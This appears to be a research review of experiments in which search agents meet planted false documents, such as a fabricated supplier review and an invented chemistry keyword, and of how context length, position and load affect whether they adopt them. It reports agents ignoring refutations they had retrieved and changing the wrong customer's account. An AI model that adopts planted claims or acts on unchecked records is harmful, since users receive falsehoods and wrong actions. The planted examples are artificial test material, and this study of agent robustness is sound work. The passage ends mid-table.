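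The pattern reverses when no falsehoods are planted. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that runs ending in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs ending in a correct one, and that 48% to 64% of the wrong runs never turned up a document containing the answer. An agent keeps looking when it has no answer, but it has no obvious reason to continue once it finds a wrong answer that looks right. A developer who treats a long search as the warning sign of a bad answer would miss the *DRNOISE* failures.

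Agents also stop too early for reasons unrelated to deception. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduces the SeekBench benchmark, whose standard is that an agent should answer only when its evidence is clear (unambiguous and directly relevant) and sufficient (enough to support a reliable answer). *DoGBench* (2026) cites a SeekBench finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. A planted summary makes this problem worse because it is unambiguous and directly relevant, and an agent that takes it at face value will treat it as sufficient.

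### Failing to find a refutation, and failing to use one

The researchers closely read three of GPT-5.4's failed runs. They chose runs that failed in different ways, so these cases don't show how common each kind of failure is.

One task asks for the code name of an experiment. GPT-5.4 searched twice and got the same five documents both times: the false summary, which gives the name as Silver Larch, and four records. The records list which archive key belongs to which name but don't connect the experiment to a key. Silver Larch and the true answer, Blue Heron, were therefore both possible, but the agent stopped searching and answered Silver Larch. In the clean condition, it searched four times and found which key belonged to the experiment.

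In another task, the agent has to find which branch had working solar panels, online battery storage and a June power cut that lasted under two hours. The false summary names Brookmere. GPT-5.4 gave that answer even though it had retrieved a record listing Brookmere's battery as under maintenance in June, which rules the branch out.

The last case is another supplier question, about April deliveries. By its seventh search, GPT-5.4 had records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. Its ninth and last search returned the record of the late shipment again, but it still answered Rook Machining, as the false summary did. In the clean condition it had found the right answer in five searches, so it didn't fail here for lack of searching.

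*DRNOISE* has a formula that separates these failures. Take an agent that has seen a false claim and hasn't yet seen anything that refutes it. The probability d that it ends up giving the false answer is

d = (1 − r)δ0 + rδ1

Here r is the probability that the agent obtains a refutation before it stops searching. δ0 is the probability that it gives the false answer if it stops without a refutation, and δ1 is the same probability if it has one. In the code-name run, the agent stopped without a refutation. In the Brookmere and Rook runs, it had one and didn't use it.

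With invented inputs of r = 0.5, δ0 = 0.9 and δ1 = 0.3, d is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The table starts from that case and changes one or two inputs at a time:

| Agent | r | δ0 | δ1 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Uses every refutation it obtains | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Finds a refutation far more often | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Often declines to answer without confirmation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
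| Finds far more refutations and uses them all | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

Better reasoning about conflicts lowers only δ1, so it doesn't help in runs where the agent never encounters a conflict. Lowering δ0 is attractive because the agent doesn't have to find anything more, only say that it hasn't confirmed the claim. However, it will then also withhold some true answers.

A refutation often takes several documents, and the agent can stop before any of them. To catch the ProcurementPulse review, an agent might need the directory entry for Orison, a record that assigns a shipment to Orison's code, and the arrival time of that shipment. Suppose that the agent stops with probability s before each of m such steps, that every search it does make finds the next piece, and that it gives the false answer whenever it stops early. The probability of a false answer is then

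1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. An agent that is 80% likely to continue at each step therefore gives the false answer on almost half of the corrupted tasks. In the proof's construction, the agent stops early only after seeing a false claim and always answers correctly once it has a refutation, so the same agent would score 100% in the clean condition.

Real searches sometimes find nothing useful, which gives the agent more occasions to stop. If each search makes progress with probability p, and the agent has an unlimited budget, the probability of completing the refutation is

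((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))^m

For s = 0.2, p = 0.5 and m = 3, this is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%, so the agent would give the false answer about 70% of the time. A larger search budget doesn't help an agent that has already stopped. The researchers didn't estimate s or p for any real model, and a real agent's chance of stopping surely varies from step to step. The formulas show that an agent can perform well in clean conditions and still fail often, but they don't explain why GPT-5.4 fails.

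A refutation can also appear in a list of search results without the agent ever opening it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a wrong hint raised the share of answers that named the hinted candidate from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Ten Qwen3.5 runs adopted the hint. Eight of those ten had the page with the correct answer in their search results, but the agent opened it in only three. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the hint retrieved the page at all. Better search results might therefore help Nemotron, while Qwen3.5 mostly needed to open what it had already found. (It may have learned something from the previews, which can contain evidence too.)

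*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which used short documents in artificial worlds, found that agents that opened counter-evidence more often did not necessarily give more accurate answers. This is a reason to be careful with any remedy judged by how many pages agents open.

### What changes the outcome

To locate GPT-5.4's failure, the *DRNOISE* researchers changed its instructions or its access to evidence. All of these results are from tasks that include the false summary:

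| Setting | Correct | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 12 of 100 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 of 100 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 of 100 | 19.8% |
| Instruction to cite two records, not summaries | 64 of 100 | 21.0% |
| One chain replaced by a report stating the true answer | 63 of 100 | 35.8% |
| All records supplied, no search | 91 of 100 | 8.0% |

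When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all of a task's records directly, it solved all 100 tasks without the false summary and 91 with it. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched to the false answer when it had to search. GPT-5.4 could usually tell that the records outweighed the summary, but in most of its failures, something about having to search kept it from doing so.

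In the formula, supplying everything sets r to 1, which leaves a δ1 of 8%. This doesn't show that nearly all of the remaining deference comes from records the agent never found, because supplying the records also puts them side by side. In a search, they arrive a few at a time among unrelated documents, where δ1 may be higher. The late Rook shipment is one such case. *Cognitive Bias Signatures* also suggests this, since the order of the first evidence affected final answers more when agents searched than when they received everything at once. That comparison too changes more than one thing, because the searching agents had to use tool calls to get their evidence.

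A report that states the true answer outright, as a page on the open web often would, raised accuracy to 63. GPT-5.4 still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved, although it could have used the remaining chain of records to work out which of the two reports was right.

The general instruction told GPT-5.4 to check that the documents it retrieved supported its answer, and to keep searching past the first plausible one. Accuracy rose from 12 to 28. Most of the failures remained, even though the agent could have found the truth by searching, unlike in the search experiments by Yang and colleagues. One reason may be that the ProcurementPulse review supports the answer "Orison", so an agent that looks for a document backing that answer will find the review.

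The two more specific instructions worked much better. One warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to side with the records in any conflict. The other required at least two independent records before the agent could answer. The researchers wrote both knowing how the trap worked, and they describe them as probes of what GPT-5.4 can do, not as defences. In the standard tasks, any document that states the answer outright is false, so a rule against relying on such documents is always right. On the open web, though, most summaries are roughly right and the records behind them are often private, so an agent with the same rule might spend a long time looking for records it can't reach, or refuse to answer.

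It is also unclear whether agents can follow a stopping rule they are given. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents, mostly small ones with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that kept querying a source after judging its results useless. Permission to answer without evidence made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but its stopping point still didn't depend on the evidence. Stating the stopping rule explicitly helped only partly.

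A developer can enforce a rule in software instead. *HALT* (2026) adds a gate to an existing search agent. It assumes a list of the claims an answer would need, one for each step of reasoning. A verifier model labels every retrieved sentence as a match, a partial match or no match for each claim, and the agent may stop only when every claim has a match. This is a sensible way to prevent early stopping, but it probably wouldn't catch the Orison review, because one sentence in it asserts both required facts. The gate also keeps the strongest label each claim has received, so a record of a late shipment found afterwards wouldn't undo a match. The gate would need a label for contradiction to deal with false documents.

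### When the truth is one page away

In *DRNOISE*, the agent has to assemble the truth. It was easier to find in the March 2026 experiment by Shah and Ozgur, who planted one false article above the truthful ones. They ran each question ten times per condition:

| Model | Correct when clean | Correct when corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
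| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All six models come from OpenAI and are now old, with the newest, GPT-5, dating from August 2025. The last two rows don't measure resistance, because those models couldn't do the task in the first place. The table also counts every kind of wrong answer, so it doesn't give an adoption rate.

GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls per question in the clean condition and 6.61 in the corrupted one, although the prompt allowed up to 100 rounds. Searches barely got longer, even though a contradiction between sources is a good reason to search more. Searches got shorter in *DRNOISE* but not here, perhaps because an agent that expects to find the answer stated on a page has less work to skip. GPT-5 made five or more calls on 62% of the corrupted questions, and o3 did so on 42%.

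Agents failed in two ways on the question about penalties under the invented Agent Accountability Act. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. The next articles in the same list of results gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

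The false article may have contributed to that second failure by calling the $2.5 million figure a common misreport. An agent that believes this expects to see the figure elsewhere, so it discounts the truthful articles before reading them. Searching for the compliance review that the false article cites would have been a better test, since no other article mentions it.

More searching didn't always help. GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of regulations and still got the order wrong. On another question, o1 made ten calls and then answered that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained the necessary information.

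Shah and Ozgur also asked for a confidence score with each answer, and the scores stayed high even as accuracy fell sharply. Software that sends an agent back to search whenever its confidence is low would therefore have caught few of these errors. The prompt had warned the models that sources might contain fabrications and asked them to cross-reference, but such a warning evidently isn't enough, as with GPT-5.4 and the general instruction to verify.

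Shah and Ozgur suggest that models anchor on whatever comes first. However, they tested only the top position, and rank made little difference to the research agents described in the previous section. A retrieved claim's content may therefore matter more than its rank.

### When agents do check

Other experiments have found agents that check claims nearly every time. In August 2026, before the three studies described earlier, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that looked up the correct code for an item. The model used it in all 144 conversations. It adopted none of the 96 wrong codes, so the true adoption rate for this task is probably below about 3%. It gave the correct code in the other 48 conversations.

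The tool was free, took one step and was always right, and the prompt invited the model to use it. Bronder also changed other parts of the prompt, so comparing this run with the later studies doesn't isolate the tool's effect. The run does show that Claude Opus 5 will drop a wrong code when a dependable check is available, so its adoption of wrong codes in the other studies doesn't necessarily reflect a settled preference for whatever a record contains.

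*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026) reports results for newer models. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and adds that it is empty, but the folder's record lists one item. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never carried out such requests when the record showed that the user was wrong. They always carried them out when the user was right, so a general reluctance to act doesn't explain the result. When the record gave only a count of the items, the models opened the items in 86% to 100% of runs.

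The earlier agents were also more likely to act correctly when they looked further. In a related task, a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a name, and the search shows one matching reservation but states that there are two. Earlier agents rarely cancelled anything after opening the second reservation, but they cancelled in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't open it. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it went from opening the second reservation in 8% of runs to 95%, and from cancelling in 95% of runs to 3%. The three newest models opened the second reservation every time and never cancelled.

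Their caution depended on being told that the search results might be incomplete. When the search returned one of the two reservations with no sign of the other, the same three models cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. When a note said that other reservations might also match, they cancelled it in 3% to 14%. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, the lookup tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, the two newest models tested there changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. The paper includes a proof that no agent can avoid this error through further lookups if every permitted lookup returns the same result whether there is one record or two. In that case, the agent can only ask the user.

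Open web search lacks most of what made checking easy in these experiments. The folder's record is authoritative, plainly contradicts the user, and is at most one step away. There, the user makes the false claim and the tool corrects it, whereas on the web the tool itself returns the false claim. A web agent has to work out which document could refute the claim, find it, and then decide which of two fallible sources to believe. The newest models may well do this better than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5 did, but success with folders and reservations is weak evidence that they do.

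*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tests a setting closer to the web, in which shopping agents receive a search snippet containing a claim planted to steer their choice. In a sample of responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 took the claim at face value 70% to 100% of the time in every product category. Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the claim in 60% of its responses about beauty products, where every listing included a full list of ingredients. Since it accepted the claim in at least 70% of its beauty-product responses, it must have both checked and accepted the claim in at least 30% of them.

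## How context length, position and load affect adoption

In its clean runs on *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 read an average of at most about 18,000 tokens of retrieved text per task. A deep research agent can collect many times that amount while it also plans, takes notes and formats a report. One might expect such an agent to check less and believe more. But people use "long context" for at least five different things, which need not affect adoption in the same way. In the museum example, where one page names Ines Carver as director and the museum's own announcement names Daniel Okoro, they look like this:

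| What changes | In the museum example | What it could do to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Pages about opening hours and model ships surround both names | Weaken both pages, so that the model falls back on prior knowledge |
| Length of the false passage | The Carver page grows from a sentence to twenty paragraphs | Raise it if the extra text looks like evidence, lower it if the extra text buries the claim |
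| Position | The Carver page comes first, in the middle or last | Raise or lower it, depending on where the announcement is |
| Competing documents | Further pages name the directors of similar museums | Hide the refutation, or supply another one |
| A second task | The agent must also translate each page | Leave less capacity for comparing the two pages |

Load means demands on the model that compete with checking a claim. A second task is the clearest example. Documents that the model could easily confuse with the right one also impose some load, but ten thousand tokens of irrelevant text may impose very little if the model can ignore them. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes "context saturation", in which irrelevant information draws attention away from the relevant tokens, from interference caused by switching between tasks.

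### Attention dilution

A language model combines information from its context through attention. Each attention head, one of many small units that work in parallel, gives every token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score of j) over all tokens j

This conversion is the softmax function. If the claim about Carver were a single token that one head scored 5 points above each of n filler tokens, its weight would be 148 / (148 + n), since e^5 is about 148. That is about 60% among 100 filler tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. The weight falls because more tokens share it, not because the claim's score drops.

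If the true claim about Okoro is added with the same score, each claim gets 37% of the weight among 100 filler tokens and 1.4% among 10,000. If the false claim scores one point higher, it gets 2.7 times the weight of the true one, however much filler there is. Dilution reduces the weight of both claims by the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself predict more adoption.

Dilution could still change the balance between the context and prior knowledge, because knowledge stored in the parameters doesn't compete for weight in this way. In a longer context, a model that already knows about Okoro might adopt Carver less often. A model that remembers the previous director, Ruth Lindqvist, would also be less likely to learn from the museum's announcement.

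Real models have many attention heads in many layers, and training can teach them to score relevant tokens higher. A score of 9.6 instead of 5 would keep the claim's share of attention at 60% among 10,000 filler tokens. The example illustrates how filler can reduce attention to a claim, but only experiments can show how much this affects a given model.

### The same claim with more filler

In the closest test, Fouilhé and colleagues put up to 1,024 tokens of filler between a false statement about a capital city and the question. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells raised the rate of false answers by 63.8 percentage points in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 38.8 points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B. Dilution of the false statement by the filler could explain only the decrease.

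The direction of the effect varied even within the Pythia family, where more of this text steadily lowered the rate in the two smallest models. True statements about other countries' capitals lowered the rate at almost every size. A given number of tokens therefore has no fixed effect. These models completed raw text and had ten tokens to answer, so they could do little reasoning and could not search.

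Neutral filler had much less effect in two studies that gave models an ordinary task. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), GPT-4o and QwenVL-2.5-7B answered image questions they had previously got right. Their accuracy stayed close to 100% as neutral paragraphs accumulated over several rounds, but a single persuasive false paragraph lowered it much more.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on common sense, factual questions and moral judgements. A false passage about the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and content-free filler of the same length lowered it by at most 6 points, except that irrelevant false passages lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on the moral judgements by 19 points.

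Those two studies added filler one paragraph at a time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested contexts of up to 512,000 tokens, using an invented reference work about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. Some questions asked whether a false figure was right, such as a star's width of 500,000 kilometres when the text gave 412,000. The false claim in this test therefore came from the user rather than the document.

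The five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models) agreed with the false figure in only 19 of more than 5,700 answers, and in at most 8.3% of answers for any combination of model, text format and length. They declined to answer more often as the context grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined at 2,000 tokens but declined 89.6% of the time at 128,000, the longest context it could take. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000.

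A long context thus made these models worse at correcting a falsehood but not much more likely to accept one. In terms of the *DRNOISE* formula, they had a low δ0, the probability of giving the false answer without finding a refutation. An agent may do worse with a false web page, because the page doesn't include a question about whether its figures are right. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

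Eliav also describes a large set of trials by Prasad (2026) that tested how a conversation's length and content separately affect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Length reliably affected sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreeing or correcting had a much larger effect.

### Off-topic text is not always neutral

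Text can affect a model's judgement of a claim even when it is unrelated to that claim. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy. The models were Gemma 4 E4B, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the questions came after a passage about everyday activities unrelated to wind energy. These passages made all five models more likely to accept the false claims, by about 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. Acceptance of the false claims rose by 14.22 points more than acceptance of matching true statements.

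The comparison with true statements cannot fully rule out a general tendency to answer "accept", because the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, which left only 11 points to gain. Suppose they initially accepted 30% of the false claims (an invented figure), and a passage multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.8 for every statement. Acceptance would rise from 30% to 44% for false claims and from 89% to 94% for true ones. The increase would be about 9 points larger for false claims, even though the models were not especially susceptible to them. However, Zheng and colleagues report little average effect on true statements, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

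The baseline for these tests had no passage, so the effect could come from what the passages said or from the presence of any text. The researchers also compared the probabilities of two answer labels, so the models had no chance to reason or abstain.

Mentioning an option can make a model more likely to choose it, even if the mention is critical. In a shopping task with one correct choice, a review of an inferior product's packaging or looks raised the probability of choosing that product by 19.24 percentage points if the review was favourable and by 17.10 if it was critical. Refuting a false claim might likewise make a model more likely to adopt it, since a page that refutes the rumour about Carver also puts her name in the context.

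Zheng and colleagues found that models making everyday decisions became more cautious after reading accounts of past failures and less cautious after reading accounts of success. They tested two changes that might reduce these effects. When the accounts arrived as a tool return, both effects persisted in four of the five models, but Mistral Small 3.2 became less cautious after reading about failures. Instructing models to read critically reduced the effect of the failure accounts by about 37% but slightly increased the effect of the success accounts.

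### Belief drift after long reading

A whole book on the subject can shift a model's opinions further. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models 51 political survey questions before and after an activity. In one version, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In the other, it researched the topic itself with a web agent. These are the shares of stated positions that changed:

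| Model | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect because the agents kept only short excerpts and summaries. In a test with 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of reading, longer conservative texts generally changed more answers. Progressive texts tended to change answers early or not at all. The models leaned progressive at the start, so their answers had more room to move in a conservative direction.

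To see whether particular passages caused the drift, the researchers masked the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83.3% to 90.0% of cases with conservative texts, whether they masked 10 sentences or 200. (These rates are far above 27.2% because this analysis used a small selection of texts and questions.) The researchers conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its answer in 90.0% of cases when it read only the 50 most closely related sentences. This short excerpt worked as well as the rest of the book, so Grok 4 didn't need a long text to change its answer.

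The study didn't include an equally long neutral book for comparison, so it doesn't measure the effect of length alone. It also measured opinions rather than belief in false claims, and a long argument may be a decent reason to change an opinion. Grok 4 only read the texts in its context, though AIhub's summary for general readers, *The malleable mind* (2026), describes it as having been trained on them. Its parameters stayed the same, so in a new session without the texts, or notes on them, it would start from its original positions.

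### Position in the context

Liu, Lin and colleagues described the best-known position effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Across six model families, models retrieved information better from the beginning or end of a long context than from the middle. Eliav reports that Hong and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to 18 commercial models and contexts of up to 500,000 tokens, and that no model retrieved information reliably over the whole length it was supposed to handle.

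A U-shaped curve alone can't predict whether an agent will adopt a false claim, because the effect depends on where both the true and false pages appear. If the false Carver page is in the middle and the museum's announcement is at the end, the curve predicts that the agent will favour the truth, and swapping the pages reverses the prediction. An experiment that moves only the false page can't distinguish a preference for certain positions from a preference for whichever page comes later.

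Newer work also suggests that the surrounding text matters. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests each of three kinds of filler (maths problems with solutions, maths problems alone, and unrelated prose) at context lengths of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, to separate the effect of position from that of similar content. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital 7.8% of the time when the false statement was in the middle of a 512-token list of other capitals, and 29.6% when it came before the list. This resembles the effect Liu and colleagues described.

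Text about plant cells produced a different pattern. Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 40.7% of the time when the false statement came right before the question, but 92.5% of the time when 128 tokens of this text separated the two. If the model simply favored recent text, the separation would have lowered the rate.

The closest evidence for agents comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that rank in the search results hardly affected adoption. But a document's rank differs from its position in the context. Moving a document from first to tenth place shifts it by nine documents, while a research agent's context may hold the results of dozens of searches. The lowest result of the last search is closer to the final answer than the top result of the first search.

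### Length of the false passage

A longer passage can add reasons to believe a claim or only add words. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from the United States medical licensing exam. After the model answered a question, the user sent it a passage that favoured a wrong option and asked it to reconsider. GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, which were medically accurate and didn't contradict the right answer, so they were misleading rather than false.

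At their usual length of 4 to 10 sentences, passages presented as retrieved information lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.2% to 13.5%, GPT-4.1's from 92.5% to 47.8%, and MedGemma 27B's from 84.7% to 27.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell to 69.6% when the user just asked it to check its assumptions, so the content of the passages did not cause all of its drop.

The researchers then wrote passages of 1, 10 and 20 sentences. For GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, longer passages in favour of the wrong option did more damage. For Claude Sonnet 4, the extra damage diminished as the passages grew. Other passages described unusual cases in which the right answer might not apply. These had about the same effect on GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B at every length, but the longer versions did less harm to Claude Sonnet 4 than the short ones. Manczak and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated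 the longer versions as irrelevant.

Becker and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors were slightly less likely with longer passages when they analysed 10,278 passages written in eight styles. For each standard deviation of extra length, a single model's odds of error fell by 13%. If a passage of average length caused an error half the time, one that was a standard deviation longer would do so about 47% of the time. The analysis controlled for style, but the researchers didn't set the lengths, so the longer passages may have differed in other ways. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) found no consistent increase in susceptibility with length.

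These results could be reconciled if longer text increases adoption mainly when it adds support for the claim. The medical passages probably gave more clinical reasons as they grew, while rewriting a plain false fact as satire or clickbait adds words but few reasons. Repetition is an exception in some models, since it increases adoption without adding support. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice in a row, every Pythia model gave it 85% to 97% of the time.

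### Competing documents and scattered evidence

Additional documents help an agent only if they address the claim. Yu and colleagues kept the number of search results at ten and varied how many were false. Models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time even when nine of the ten results neither supported nor contradicted it.

Documents that resemble the right one can confuse a model. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) placed a problem among other problems and varied their number and similarity. They tested five open models: Qwen3 in three sizes, Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B. On maths problems and chains of linked facts, the models still performed well with a moderate number of extra problems. On analogies, where each extra problem suggested another possible rule, accuracy fell faster, and similar problems reduced it more than dissimilar ones.

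Shuffling the text had a larger effect, although it added nothing to the length. The table compares it with a second task, in which the models also had to do some arithmetic. The figures are mean accuracies before and after each change:

| Type of problem | Arithmetic as a second task | Sentences shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 88.3% to 85.1% | 89.5% to 55.1% |
| Chains of linked facts | 97.2% to 94.3% | 97.9% to 83.7% |
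| Analogies | 45.0% to 38.6% | 49.7% to 18.5% |

A searching agent often gets its evidence in a similarly mixed order, which may partly explain why GPT-5.4 did far better on *DRNOISE* when it received all the records at once. This is a guess, because Gupta and colleagues planted no false claims.

They also trained a small classifier to recognise high-load prompts from a model's internal activations. On new problems, it separated high from low load with a mean AUROC of 0.907 for the four changes other than the number of problems. Prompt length alone scored 0.565, where guessing would score 0.5. Steering the activations towards the low-load pattern improved answers about long documents too little for a user to notice, by an average of 0.42 points on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

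Irrelevant records can also make an agent search more. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), adding such records increased the average number of information requests by 1.65 for an agent based on DeepSeek, 0.67 for one based on GLM and 0.33 for one based on Qwen, though the last increase could be due to chance. The extra requests may not have improved the agents' decisions, since the count includes requests made after the agent had already acted. By contrast, GPT-5.4 searched less when given the false summary in *DRNOISE*, which seemed to supply an answer.

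### A second task

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, separated the effect of doing a second task from that of seeing extra text. They gave models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked who had blended whom. In a second condition, the model had to ignore sums scattered among the words. In a third, it had to solve them before answering.

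GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more mistakes on implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy. Like people under load, the three models tended to answer according to the more plausible reading, for example that the bartender had blended the cocktail. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did about as badly when they only had to ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the messy text alone was enough to cause their mistakes. Emura and Sugawara contrast these results with a 2024 study by Asami and Sugawara, in which longer sentences lowered accuracy on both plausible and implausible sentences.

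If an agent also relies more on plausibility when it is busy, a second task should make it adopt plausible falsehoods more often and absurd ones less often. It should also be more likely to reject truths that sound wrong. An experiment that used only plausible false claims would miss the last two effects and wrongly suggest that load simply makes the agent more gullible.

Controls like the ignored sums are essential because added text can impair a model even when it contains no task. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models counted while they carried out various second tasks. In two of three open models, text placed before the sequence could shorten the count whether or not it contained a task. For Claude Sonnet 5, only following a chain of pointers reliably impaired counting. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, only a grid task did, and that result is less secure. Claude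 Sonnet 5 counted as well with the grid task as with the control text, but got the grid wrong about a third of the time.

Agents nearly always have a second task, because developers tell them how to format answers and cite sources. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that a formatting instruction lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, by 6% to 10% in every model tested. It also reports a much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% on single maths problems without the instruction to 27% on three problems in a row with it. The instruction may not be responsible for all of that drop, because the number of problems also changed.

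An agent also has to follow an instruction to verify claims alongside all its other instructions. When Eliav gave models a list of rules for an essay, Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. It could still have followed most of the rules in each essay, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. But a developer who adds "verify" to a long list of rules can't assume that the agent will always apply it.

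### Why role-play does not impose load

Researchers can also simulate load by telling a model to answer as a distracted person would. In *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Glinkowski (2026) had AI personas of young adults judge true and false statements under simulated no, low and high load. High load lowered the personas' accuracy and confidence, while low load made no significant difference. Glinkowski warns against treating the results as direct evidence about real young adults.

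Telling a language model in its prompt that it is distracted doesn't test how load affects it. The prompt adds a few words but no second task, so the model can use the same computation as before to produce the answer a distracted person would be likely to give. If its training text describes distracted people making more mistakes, a capable model may reproduce that pattern. The effect then reflects what the model has learned about people, and a better model might imitate them more convincingly.

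A real effect of load should appear even when the model isn't told that it is under load, and it should grow with the difficulty of the second task. Researchers should also be able to check that the model is doing that task. Emura and Sugawara checked this by discarding trials with wrong sums.

### An experiment for agents

There seems to be no experiment yet that keeps a false claim fixed in a search agent's results and varies only the filler or a second task. *DRNOISE* would be a good starting point because each of its tasks already comes with and without the false document. A first version could combine three factors:

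| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| False document | Absent, present |
| Filler added to the tool returns | None, 50,000 tokens of unrelated prose |
| Second task | Absent, present but to be ignored, to be solved |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions, or 1,200 runs per model with 100 tasks. Filler and load can change what an agent searches for, so the experiment would need two versions. In one, the agent searches freely, which shows the total effect on users. In the other, the software replays the same recorded tool results in every condition, which shows how the agent treats evidence it is known to have received.

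Researchers should count correct answers, planted answers, other errors and refusals separately. If filler or load merely makes the agent worse at the task, accuracy will also fall in runs without the false document. The best measure of a specific effect on adoption is the change in conditional deference on tasks that the agent solves in every condition when the false document is absent.

The false document shouldn't be too persuasive, because that leaves little room for an increase. GPT-5.4's conditional deference is already 84.0% for the trade review, whereas the forum post, at 54.3%, would leave room in both directions. A hundred tasks may also be too few. If 30 of them changed their outcome between two conditions, the margin of error for the difference in adoption would be about 11 percentage points either way, and halving it would take 400 tasks. A second round could move the false document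 around the context, or make it ten times as long without adding evidence.

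## Whether a false claim survives into the final answer and after correction

A false claim that an agent reads on a page reaches the user only if it stays in the agent's notes and drafts. At each step, the agent may drop the claim, or keep it but drop the reasons to doubt it.

One of the false conclusions planted by Zhu and colleagues answers a question about simulating catalysts in an electric field. It says that Gaussian 23, supposedly a 2024 release of a chemistry program, has a keyword called isotropic_field that solves the problem. In the news-style version of the document, an invented research centre reports the gain in accuracy, and an unnamed survey "suggests" how many groups use the keyword. The notes, draft and report in this table are invented to show what an agent could do with that page:

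| Stage | Text | No longer there |
|---|---|---|
| Page | A research centre reports that isotropic_field improves accuracy by at least 17.3%; a survey suggests that 92% of groups use it | Nothing |
| Notes | isotropic_field: +17.3% accuracy, 92% adoption | Who reported it, and the word "suggests" |
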